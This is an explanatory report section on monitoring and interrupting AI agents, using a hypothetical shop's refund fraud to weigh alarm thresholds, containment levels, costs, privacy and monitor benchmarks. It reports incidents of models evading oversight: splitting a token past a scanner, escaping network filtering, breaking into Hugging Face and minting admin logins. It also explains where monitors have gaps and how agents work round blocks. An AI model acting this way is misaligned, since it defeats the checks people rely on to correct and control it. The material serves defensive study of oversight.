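Larger groups are much less likely to be accidental. With 10,000 refunds a month, about 15 postcodes would appear three or more times by chance, but usually none would appear four times. The shop could therefore wait for a fourth refund before investigating, which would cost it $180 if the refunds were fraudulent. It could also require two matching clues, such as postcode and product. This helps less when the clues are related, as they would be if a local shop had sold a faulty batch.

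Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so agents given similar tasks can act in similar ways across many sessions without any contact. For example, the agent that started the main July message board didn't know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. A log of what each agent had read would help to show whether similar behaviour came from contact between agents.

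A real connection can also be innocent, as with the school's forty refunds to one card. To clear the school, someone would have to check whether it had bought forty tablet covers.

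## When should a monitor interrupt, and what does it cost?

While someone checks whether the school really bought forty tablet covers, the shop's agent can either keep paying refunds or stop. If it keeps paying and the customer is a fraudster, the shop will have recorded the theft without preventing it. If it stops and the customer is the school, the shop will have needlessly annoyed a good customer.

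### Does watching count as control?

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that observing an agent is not the same as governing it. A monitor is a separate system that reads the outputs and logs the agent's software exposes. It can detect some violations after they occur but can't prevent any, and it misses anything the agent does through channels the monitor doesn't cover.

McCann supports this with a calculation. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions escapes it is

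1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% is a share of routes, and the formula treats it as a share of actions. An agent may never use the uncovered route in ordinary work, or it may go straight there after a block elsewhere.

The actions are also unlikely to be independent, because an agent tends to use the same few tools throughout a session. Suppose 1 session in 100 runs on a machine that the monitor doesn't cover, and the monitor fully covers the other 99. It still misses 1% of actions, but only 1% of sessions contain a missed action. If actions were independent, 63% of 100-action sessions would contain one.

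Most missed actions are also harmless. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 1% of actions at random, the chance of a missed harmful action in a 100-action session is about 0.01%. That figure understates the risk from an agent that looks for gaps, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split a token to get it past a scanner. But when the harm takes many steps, missing a few at random hardly matters. A monitor that missed 1% of the shop's refunds would usually record at least 39 of the 40. McCann's argument is strongest for harm that takes one action, such as deleting a database.

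McCann also concedes that a monitor with the authority and the means to block an agent can prevent violations, and calls such a monitor a "governance boundary" instead. So the objection applies fully to a monitor that only sends reports. If a monitor can pause a session, like the one OpenAI described in July 2026, the objection applies only to the routes it doesn't cover.

McCann's remedy is to rebuild the agent's software so that the agent can only write requests, and a single gate carries out or refuses every one. The gate added almost no delay in McCann's test, where the median action took 0.23 milliseconds with it and 0.24 without. McCann works at Mashin, a company with a system of this kind, but acknowledges that most existing agent software would need a redesign and that the gate enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one. The gate would still be useful to a trajectory monitor,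 which needs a complete record and a place to stop the next action.

### From a log entry to a rollback

A monitor doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting the agent down. The shop has at least seven possible responses, roughly in order of severity:

| Response | What happens in the shop | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The system records the alarm for later | Almost none |
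| Warn | The agent or the user gets a message, and work continues | A distraction |
| Require approval | The next refund waits for a person | One customer waits, and a reviewer loses a few minutes |
| Remove a tool | The agent can answer questions but can't pay refunds | Everyone in that session who is owed a refund waits |
| Pause | The session stops but keeps its place | The whole task waits |
| Terminate | The session ends | Work is lost or left half done |
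| Roll back | The shop reverses the refunds | Honest customers lose money they were owed |

Rolling back repairs damage, whereas the other responses limit further damage, so a shop may need to pause the agent first and roll back later. Rollback also works only where the system can undo the action. The shop might reverse a card refund the same day, but it can't undo sending a customer's address to a stranger.

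MI9, the framework from Wang and colleagues, has four levels of containment between normal operation and termination:

1. **State-preserving monitoring.** The agent keeps working while the system collects more data and adds human checkpoints for high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent may finish its current task but can't start new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
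3. **Tool restriction.** The agent loses some kinds of tool or gets a safer version, such as read-only access.
4. **Execution isolation.** The agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but fake responses, so people can study its behaviour without risk to anyone outside.

MI9 terminates an agent only for critical violations that these levels fail to contain, because stopping an agent abruptly can itself do damage. Wang and colleagues at Barclays give the example of a trading agent stopped after making one of two paired trades, which leaves the bank with a risk that the second trade would have cancelled. A more autonomous agent faces stricter containment for the same violation, and restrictions on an agent may extend to the helpers it has started.

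The fourth level may be less informative than it sounds, since some recent models consider whether they are being tested. If the alarm was false, this level also causes a problem for the shop, because the agent will have told customers about refunds that nobody paid.

Detecting a violation is easier than stopping it in time. In synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, but it gave an early signal for only 67% of them and blocked 58% of attempts. Two rival setups blocked 12% and 2%.

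### How sure does the shop have to be?

The right response depends on how much damage the agent could do while somebody investigates. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is correct, *L* the loss that a pause would prevent during the review, and *C* the cost of pausing an honest session. Pausing is worthwhile on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

Suppose the shop's agent pays a fraudulent refund every three minutes, and pausing an honest session costs $10 in staff time and goodwill. If a review takes 30 minutes, the agent could pay ten more refunds in that time, so *L* is $450. The shop should pause if the chance of fraud exceeds 10 / 460, or about 2%. In the earlier made-up example, the chance of fraud was 4% after two refunds to the same card, 14% after three and 39% after four:

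| Review time | Share of money recoverable | Loss during review | Pause above | Pause at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | None | $450 | 2% | Second refund |
| 30 minutes | 80% | $90 | 10% | Third refund |
| 3 minutes | None | $45 | 18% | Fourth refund |

The manager who waited to be 90% sure was therefore far too patient, at least for a pause. Ninety percent might be a sensible standard for closing a customer's account. The faster the shop can review an alarm, and the more it can recover, the longer it can let the agent work. (The sums assume that a pause costs $10 however long it lasts. In reality a half-hour wait annoys people more than a short one, which would raise the threshold somewhat.)

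Nannini and colleagues argue that for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is not enough if it leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Their examples of irreversible actions include emails to outsiders, financial transactions and changes to a live database. If that risk remains, the provider needs a real-time control, such as a confirmation prompt, an undo function or a limit that the deployer can adjust.

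Another rule needs no estimate of *p*. In February 2026, Spain's data-protection authority advised that an agent shouldn't do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action that affects people. The shop's agent does all three when it reads a stranger's ticket, looks up an account and pays a refund. The rule is crude, but the shop can apply it before the agent has handled any tickets.

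### Holding only the doubtful part

Pausing a whole session over one doubtful action wastes a lot of work and tempts companies to switch the monitor off. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the software hold the doubtful action and trace which planned actions depend on it. Only those actions wait with it, and the agent continues with the rest. Once a person has decided on the doubtful action, the system checks the waiting actions again before they run, because the situation may have changed.

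If the shop holds a refund, for example, it should also hold the email that says "your refund is on its way". The agent can still answer another customer's question about delivery times.

The difficulty is deciding which actions count as depending on the held one. Nannini and colleagues would suspend only actions that use its output. The seventh refund to a card doesn't use any output from the sixth, so the agent would pay it while the sixth was still under review. To prevent that, the shop would also have to hold everything that shares the suspicious feature, in this case the card. If the doubt is about the agent itself, perhaps because it has read planted instructions, everything it does afterwards is doubtful, so the shop should pause the whole session.

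### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published unusually specific rules about monitoring and interruption. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on its main reinforcement-learning runs. The company had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools.

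The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They are stricter for Astra, which was then unreleased. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability, roughly the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems on its own. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever it runs with tools.

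Small classifiers check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they must then do so immediately.

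The second limit shifts the burden of proof. In June, on-call staff had looked at agents using a hidden message board and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Under the August rules, a top-priority alarm leads to a pause unless somebody can show that the activity is harmless. This will produce some unnecessary pauses. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures, but if, for example, 10 of 100 such alarms were real and staff could clear 80% of the false ones in time, they would pause 28 runs, 18 of them unnecessarily. That seems acceptable when the other 10 pauses are needed and a model may be breaking into another company.

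A rule for pausing an agent is of little use if the pause fails. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, easily meeting its target, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

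### Slow intrusions and instant deletions

An interruption prevents harm only if

time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm.

With OpenAI's limits, the first two terms can add up to an hour, which is short compared with the days the Hugging Face intrusion took. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and reached credentials for several internal systems. An intruder usually has to find a way in, collect passwords and gain wider access before doing the worst damage, so a pause at any of these stages can prevent the later ones.

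Stopping the agent may not be enough. Axios also reports that in a separate test run, another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself a new administrator login. After an agent is paused, someone therefore has to replace the exposed keys as well as review the transcript.

A monitor that responds within an hour can't stop a command that deletes a live database in two seconds. Even a perfect monitor would only report the loss promptly. For harm this fast, a company needs an action check that runs before the command, a tool that can't delete anything, or a backup.

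The shop's fraud is somewhere in between. At one refund every three minutes, the evidence becomes strong at the sixth refund, when the shop has lost $270. If the alert then takes 30 minutes to arrive, the agent will have paid 16 refunds. If the agent keeps working through another 30 minutes of review, it will have paid 26, and the loss will be $1,170. Pausing the agent when the alert arrives, before the review, would limit the loss to $720.

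### What the computing costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the workloads it covers, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, so if OpenAI monitored half of its inference, monitoring would add about 10% to its total inference compute, and if it monitored a tenth, about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share it monitors.

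An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost on to customers, because it comes from internal research. OpenAI and its investors therefore pay for the monitoring, which also takes up chips that researchers could have used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. A company that sells a monitored agent to the public would probably charge customers for the monitoring.

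Monitoring would cost much more if the strongest model read everything. Suppose a full review uses as much computing power as the agent's own work and catches 90% of harmful sessions. A cheap classifier costs 1% as much, catches 80% of harmful sessions and passes on 5% of all sessions for full review:

| Method | Extra compute | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every session | 100% | 90% |
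| Classifier, then full review of what it flags | 6% | 72% |
| Full review of a random 5% | 5% | 4.5% |

These figures are invented, but they show why companies use tiers. For about the same money, the tiers catch 16 times as many harmful sessions as random sampling does, though a fifth of the harmful sessions never reach the better reviewer. It also makes sense to fully review a few randomly chosen unflagged sessions to find out what the classifier misses.

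Sampling is particularly bad at finding patterns across sessions. A 5% sample keeps 5% of sessions but only 0.25% of pairs, because both sessions in a pair must be sampled. If each of the forty refunds took place in its own session, the sample would include two of them on average, with about a 14% chance of including four or more. The shop can avoid this problem by storing a few basic facts about every session, such as a coded card number, and sampling only for the expensive review.

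In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter writing on behalf of OpenAI said the company checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. Different models may catch different things. Using older ones may not save money, however, since the GPT-5 models were among the cheapest OpenAI had ever made, according to another comment.

### What it asks of reviewers

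People also have to review the alerts. OpenAI's March monitor produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that these went to specialist safety and security teams. If each alert took half an hour to review, the total would be 500 hours, or less than one full-time job over that period. In the earlier example where 1 session in 100,000 was harmful, reviewers had to read about 112 alerts for each real case, which would take 56 hours at the same rate.

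A short deadline for reviewing alarms increases the number of reviewers needed, because alarms also come at night. A week has 168 hours, so a company needs more than four employees to keep one reviewer on duty at all times, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces reasoning, plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can properly review them. Reviewers who approve request after request stop paying attention, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. People who leave a task to software gradually lose the skill they need to judge the result. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, because operators are least prepared for the rare emergencies when they are needed most.

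This position paper draws on other studies, and some of the evidence for lost skill is preliminary or comes from tasks such as essay writing. The argument is still plausible, and it makes it harder for monitor designers to decide how often to raise alarms, because frequent alarms tire reviewers and rare ones give them little practice.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers take breaks, rotate, practise regularly without AI, and write down their own judgement before reading the agent's. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should approve it. OpenAI's rules follow this only partly, since the people paged include the research teams, who presumably want their runs to continue. The automatic presumption in favour of a pause should help counter that interest.

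Poor reviews can also damage later models. If a developer trains on quick approvals as a sign of success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but have not observed it.

### Whose lives are in the records

A monitor that reads everything an agent does also reads everything people tell the agent. The shop's transcripts contain names, addresses, purchases and complaints, and a coding agent's contain its user's questions, mistakes and working hours. Customers and employees lose privacy, often without having chosen the monitor or knowing about it.

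EU law limits such records, as Nannini and colleagues explain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in an agent's prompts, outputs and logs. A company needs a lawful basis for processing the data, may use it only for stated purposes and should log no more than it needs. A company that systematically profiles people must also assess the risks in advance. A monitor that links a customer's sessions over many months might well count as profiling.

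The rules on email are stricter. The ePrivacy Directive generally forbids intercepting or storing the content of communications without the consent of the users concerned. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the directive applies to an agent that reads an inbox to draft replies. It probably also applies to a monitor that reads the agent's transcript, since the monitor would read the same emails, including those from people who don't know about the agent.

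The Spanish authority's guidance calls for companies to keep agents' memory of different users separate, delete it on a strict schedule and be able to erase one person's data on request. If a monitor keeps its own memory, such as a table of refunds per card, the shop would be wise to treat it the same way. But if the shop deletes that table every week, the monitor can't use it to detect a fraud that takes a month.

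Reviewers also lose some privacy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how long they take, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they catch planted errors. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a manager could use the data to rate staff. Reviewers who know the company times them may also leave a transcript open longer without reading it.

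### When somebody else pays

The company that runs an agent usually sets the threshold for interrupting it, but some of the losses in the formula fall on other people. The shop loses money when it misses a fraud, while an honest customer does much of the waiting after a false alarm. If the shop counts only its own losses, it will pause too readily. Customers who share a card or address with many others, such as people at schools and care homes, would wait most often.

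A company that tests powerful agents has the opposite incentive. It pays for the computing, the reviewers and the idle hours, but most of the damage from a missed alarm may occur elsewhere, as it did at Hugging Face. OpenAI later faced a two-week pause in some of its training and a Senate investigation. But before the break-in, monitoring those tests would certainly have cost OpenAI money, while much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision.

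## How can anyone tell whether a monitor works?

Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when fraud is rare. If 1 in 100 of the shop's sessions is fraudulent, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate, which is higher than a supplier's monitor advertised as "95% accurate". The shop needs to know how often the monitor misses fraud, how often it flags legitimate sessions, how early it detects fraud, which sessions it covers and how much money it would save.

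### What to measure

Many monitors score each trajectory and flag those that score above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more misbehavior but also flags more innocent runs, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. In early work on testing monitors, METR (2026) chose the threshold at which its monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. Setting different monitors to the same false-positive rate allows a fair comparison of their miss rates.

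A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for comparing monitors may be far too high for actual use. At a rate of 5%, five in six of the shop's alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every fraud.

The shop's savings also depend on coverage, lead time and the response. Say the monitor covers 95% of sessions and catches 90% of the frauds in them, and the pause works nine times in ten. A fraud costs $1,800 if nobody stops it, and pausing at the sixth refund saves $1,530. The average saving per fraud is

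0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × $1,530 ≈ $1,177,

or 65% of the loss. If the alarm came at the thirtieth refund instead, the saving would fall to about $346, or 19%, with the same miss rate, false-positive rate and precision. (The sum treats the three rates as independent. A fraudster who looked for uncovered sessions would do better.)

The monitor in *SafetyDrift* (2026), which estimates the chance of a later violation much as ProbGuard does, caught 94.7% of violations, wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs, and gave an average warning of 3.7 steps. A language model that judged one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Both figures rose when the model could also read the trajectory so far, because it raised more alarms without getting much better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones.

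Judging by the paper's margins of error, though, the test included only about 38 harmful runs. At a false-positive rate of 11.8%, the shop would still interrupt about 117 honest customers for every nine or ten frauds it caught.

### Benchmarks of recorded trajectories

The usual way to test a monitor is to give it recorded trajectories that people have already labelled. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. A language model wrote them from plans that specified the task, the tools and the point where the risk appears. Many come in pairs, in which the agent fails in one version of a scenario and avoids or handles the risk in the other. In some trajectories, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. Five human reviewers checked the whole set and corrected five of the safe-or-unsafe labels.

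GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score of 17 models, 76.7%. It caught 87.1% of the unsafe trajectories, and 68.5% of its alarms were correct. That F1 score is only about 10 points higher than the 66.4% a monitor would get on this set by flagging every trajectory. Ten of the 17 models scored below 66.4%. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5.4.

Judging from its results, GPT-5.4 flagged about 199 of the 503 safe trajectories, a false-positive rate of 40%. With the same error rates in the shop, it would flag about 9 of the 10 fraudulent sessions and 390 of the 990 honest ones, so its precision would drop from 68.5% to about 2%. Gemini 3 Flash had a lower F1 score, but the shop would probably prefer it because it flagged only about 18% of the safe trajectories. Both would raise fewer false alarms in ordinary work than on ATBench, where many of the safe trajectories are deliberately close to unsafe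 ones.

ATBench labels whole trajectories and doesn't mark the step where things went wrong, so it can't measure lead time. It also can't measure coverage, because the monitor receives every trajectory, or harm prevented, because every trajectory is already over. Li and colleagues say they are testing monitors on completed records, not measuring how often deployed agents misbehave.

StepShield, a test set from Felicia and colleagues, marks the first rogue step. It contains 9,429 trajectories of coding agents, which language models generated from 127 patterns of real incidents. Its main measure, the early intervention rate, is the share of detected rogue trajectories in which the first alarm comes at the first rogue step or soon after. A detector with 847 hand-written patterns caught 86% of the rogue trajectories, but its early intervention rate was 0.23, and alarms at random moments would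 have scored 0.24. Most of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong, so it was right about those trajectories by accident. It gave a timely alarm in only about 20% of all rogue trajectories (0.86 × 0.23). A detector that judged the meaning of the agent's actions had an early intervention rate of 0.89, but Felicia and colleagues found no method that combined good timing with few misses and few false alarms.

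Benchmarks score early alarms differently. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), the monitor sees only the harmless-looking start of a trajectory and has to predict whether it will end in an unethical act. PreAct-Bench counts a correct prediction at that stage as a success, while StepShield counts the same alarm as false. *StepSafe* (2026) counts an attack as stopped if the monitor intervenes at or before the harmful step, however early. The right scoring rule for the shop depends on whether it wants to prevent fraud or gather proof of it.

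The models tested on PreAct-Bench were poor at early detection, and they did worse when they reasoned at length first.

Recorded trajectories also tend to be short. They average nine turns in ATBench and about 13 steps in StepShield, while OpenAI's long-running model worked for hours. *StepSafe* notes that benchmark trajectories contain few agent actions before the harm, and it calls for longer ones.

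A monitor can also learn patterns specific to one benchmark instead of the signs of harm. *Agent Safety From Within* checks for this by training a monitor on five benchmarks and testing it on a sixth, which has its own safety policy. In a similar check, Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 artificial trajectories, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a set of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. This suggests that training on artificial trajectories helps a model judge real ones, although R-Judge is a fairly easy test. GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on it, compared with 69.0% on ATBench.

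### Do people agree on the answers?

A score against human labels can't be more reliable than the labels. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged 160 trajectories and gave the same label, safe or unsafe, to 128 of them, or 80%. If each annotator called half the trajectories unsafe, they would agree on 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be

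(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6,

where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 agreed with individual annotators 78% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Labels like these can't show whether a monitor is better than GPT-5.4 or just closer to one annotator's taste.

Agreement was much higher in *LPS-Bench* (2026), where two annotators disagreed on only 6 of 216 trajectories. They had a written safety criterion for each case, which probably helped a lot, just as one sentence about scope helped the permission checks. *LPS-Bench* left out the six disputed cases when scoring its automatic judge. That is reasonable for checking a judge, but a deployed monitor has to handle disputed cases too.

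StepShield's annotators agreed on where the agent went wrong with a kappa of 0.82. On ATBench, people agreed only 67.3% of the time about how an unsafe agent had failed, for example by planning badly or by choosing a malicious tool. GPT-5.4 named the labelled failure in 13.5% of unsafe trajectories, so the vague categories explain only part of its low score. Whoever receives the alarm needs to know how the agent failed, because a bad plan and a malicious tool need different fixes.

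### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is the cheapest of four ways to test a monitor:

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled benchmark | Which monitor is better at sorting the same cases | Error rates in real use |
| Replay of past incidents | Whether the monitor would catch a known failure, and when | New kinds of failure, and incidents nobody noticed |
| Planted cases in real traffic | Whether the monitor, the staff and the pause work together | Harm that doesn't resemble the planted cases |
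| Live comparison | How much harm and disruption change in use | Harm too rare to appear during the trial |

In a replay, the shop can feed the monitor the record of an old fraud one step at a time and note when the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's version also reran the model, which is more realistic but makes the results harder to interpret when the model behaves better the second time. Either way, most companies have few incidents to replay. If a monitor catches all ten of the shop's past frauds, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence).

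The shop can get more cases by planting them. An employee could open forty accounts, give them all the same test card and ask for refunds on a busy afternoon. This would test whether the monitor detects the fraud, whether anyone answers the alarm and whether the pause works. If the shop planted 300 varied frauds and caught them all, it could be fairly confident of missing less than 1% of frauds of that kind.

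A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on how the test attacks were generated. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) tested one monitor on artificial attacks generated in different ways. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the successful attacks, depending on the method. A developer could honestly publish the 0.2%, and a customer could easily mistake it for the monitor's general miss rate. AISI considers showing that artificial attacks represent the harm agents will do in use an unsolved problem. Developers can at least generate test attacks with several methods and publish the worst result along with the average.

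In a live comparison, the shop would turn the monitor on for a random half of its customers and compare the losses. It should assign cards or customers rather than sessions, since one fraud can span many sessions. Random assignment avoids the problem with Anthropic's figures on auto mode, where users had chosen their own mode. With 10,000 sessions in each half and 1 in 100 fraudulent, losses would be about $180,000 without the monitor from the earlier example and $62,000 with it, a difference the shop could easily detect. But for a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions, a trial of this size would most likely include no cases in either half.

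The unmonitored half also bears any harm the monitor would have prevented. A shop can accept that for a month. A hospital probably shouldn't, but it could compare a new monitor with its existing one instead.

### What the agent does after a block

Trajectories recorded without blocking also can't show how an agent would respond if a safeguard blocked it. Suppose the shop has two agents that behave identically until a check blocks a refund. The first agent then apologises to the customer, while the second issues store credit instead. If the shop recorded both agents without blocking anything, the records would be the same, and so would any check's scores on them. The shop couldn't tell from these records that the second agent needs a second block to stop the store credit.

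Ray proves a general version of this in *What Can Be Enforced?*, using two systems that each take two steps. When nothing is blocked, they produce the same trajectories, and the check judges both equally well. After a block at the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation, so keeping them safe takes different amounts of disruption. Therefore, no method that uses only unblocked trajectories and fixed scores can always determine how much disruption a given level of safety will require in use. Unblocked trajectories may still predict this well for agents that rarely react to a block, but testing whether an agent reacts requires blocking it.

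Repeated attempts show how large the difference can be. If a check misses a fraction β of harmful attempts, and an agent makes *H* harmful attempts with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

If a check misses 10% of single attempts, the chance that it misses at least one of five independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. To reduce that chance to 10%, the check would have to miss only about 2% of single attempts.

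The recorded 10% is consistent with other outcomes too. The chance stays at 10% if the agent gives up after its first block, or if it repeats exactly the same request and the check always returns the same result. The chance could be well above 41% if the agent learns from each refusal how to phrase the next attempt.

Ray then ran a small agent on office tasks with planted attacks, with no check and with each of two checks:

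| Check | Calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter check clearly worked, mostly by blocking nearly everything. The lighter check's improvement could be due to chance.

Ray also compared results on each of 389 tasks with and without each check. With the stricter check, 34 attacks succeeded only when the check was off and 5 only when it was on. With the lighter check, 29 succeeded only when it was off and 22 only when it was on. A test on recordings of the agent running without a check would have counted all 22 as safe. Ray treats these cases as proof that blocking changes what agents do. That is probably right, but if the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, some of the 22 attacks would have succeeded on another run without the check.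 Running the unchecked agent twice on the same tasks would show roughly how many.

Trajectory monitors have this problem to different degrees. A monitor that pauses the session until a person decides gives the agent little chance to try again, so its recorded scores should carry over fairly well. The effect of a monitor that only warns the agent depends entirely on how the agent responds.

Ray proposes that anyone reporting on such a safeguard should state the rule it enforces, the information it trusts, its miss and false-block rates at the chosen threshold, whether the agent can tell that it has been blocked, and where the test cases came from. The report should also include paired reruns.

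### Does a good result last?

A test result describes one monitor watching one agent at one time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system, so it depends on the agent as well as the monitor. Newer models are getting harder to monitor, so a company that upgrades its agent should test its monitor again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

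There is little research on how well systems work over time. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers and sorted them by what each tried to validate. They put 105 under agents' behaviour and only 14 under temporal validity, meaning whether a system remains acceptable as its memory, software and surroundings change. Only one study was in the category for monitoring over time in physical systems.

The review found only one study of this kind and did not assess its quality. It may also have missed others. One person screened the papers, and the review covers only work that appeared by March 2026, before ATBench, PreAct-Bench and *StepSafe*. The searches used terms such as "agentic" and "LLM agent", so they could easily miss work by engineers who monitor pumps or aircraft and never use those words. Methods such as CUSUM are decades old, so the gap is more likely in work that applies such methods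 to AI agents that control machinery.

### Checking a developer's claims

Outsiders find it especially hard to judge the monitors that AI companies run on their own internal agents, because the company holds the traffic, the monitor and the results. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims that a developer should be able to defend. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which wants independent evaluators to work inside the company, try to verify or refute each claim, and publish what they find.

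The first claim, coverage, is that monitors run everywhere the company uses its agents internally. To check this, evaluators need a list of all agent activity from a source other than the monitor, such as records of computing use, and must compare it with the activity the monitor covered. Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of Redwood Research, attempted something like this for *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They spent three weeks at OpenAI in July and August, with access to its code and its monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

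*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of internal traffic from the coding tool Codex was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used OpenAI's models through another internal route, the Responses API, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%, with a lot of uncertainty. In March, OpenAI had said that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic. The figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different traffic at different times, but a reader of the March figure would have had little reason to suspect that up to a quarter of another kind of traffic might go unmonitored.

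The second claim, about capability, is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, meaning a model running inside the company that the company does not control. Real cases are few, so the evidence would have to come mainly from planted attacks. Given AISI's result, evaluators should design some of these attacks themselves. They should also ask for the false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything would satisfy the claim as worded.

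The third claim is that the monitors are trusted. A monitor built from the developer's own model might share the agent's faults, or even cooperate with the agent. Evaluators could test whether the monitor judges copies of itself more leniently than another company's monitor does. They also need to know whether an agent could switch the monitor off or change its instructions. Rein and Kaufman investigated this at OpenAI, and one vulnerability they found could have let hundreds of agent actions go unmonitored.

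The proposal as a whole is meant to establish whether people would notice an agent that subverted a monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. The best evidence about disclosure would be a drill in which evaluators planted a serious case without warning and recorded who learned of it, when, and what they told anyone outside the company.

The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking. A developer could therefore defend all six claims and still detect a rogue agent too late to stop it. Evaluators would have to measure prevented harm separately.

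The case for outside evaluators is about both access and incentives. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every deployment or how its staff respond to an alarm. And a company that finds a gap in its own monitoring has reasons to understate it. Apollo has an interest in making this case, because it is becoming one of these evaluators.

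METR (2026) tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Current practice is more limited. In November, Apollo announced *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, including what they were not allowed to examine. Rein and Kaufman gave their full 61-page report only to OpenAI. The company says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators have not checked the fixes.
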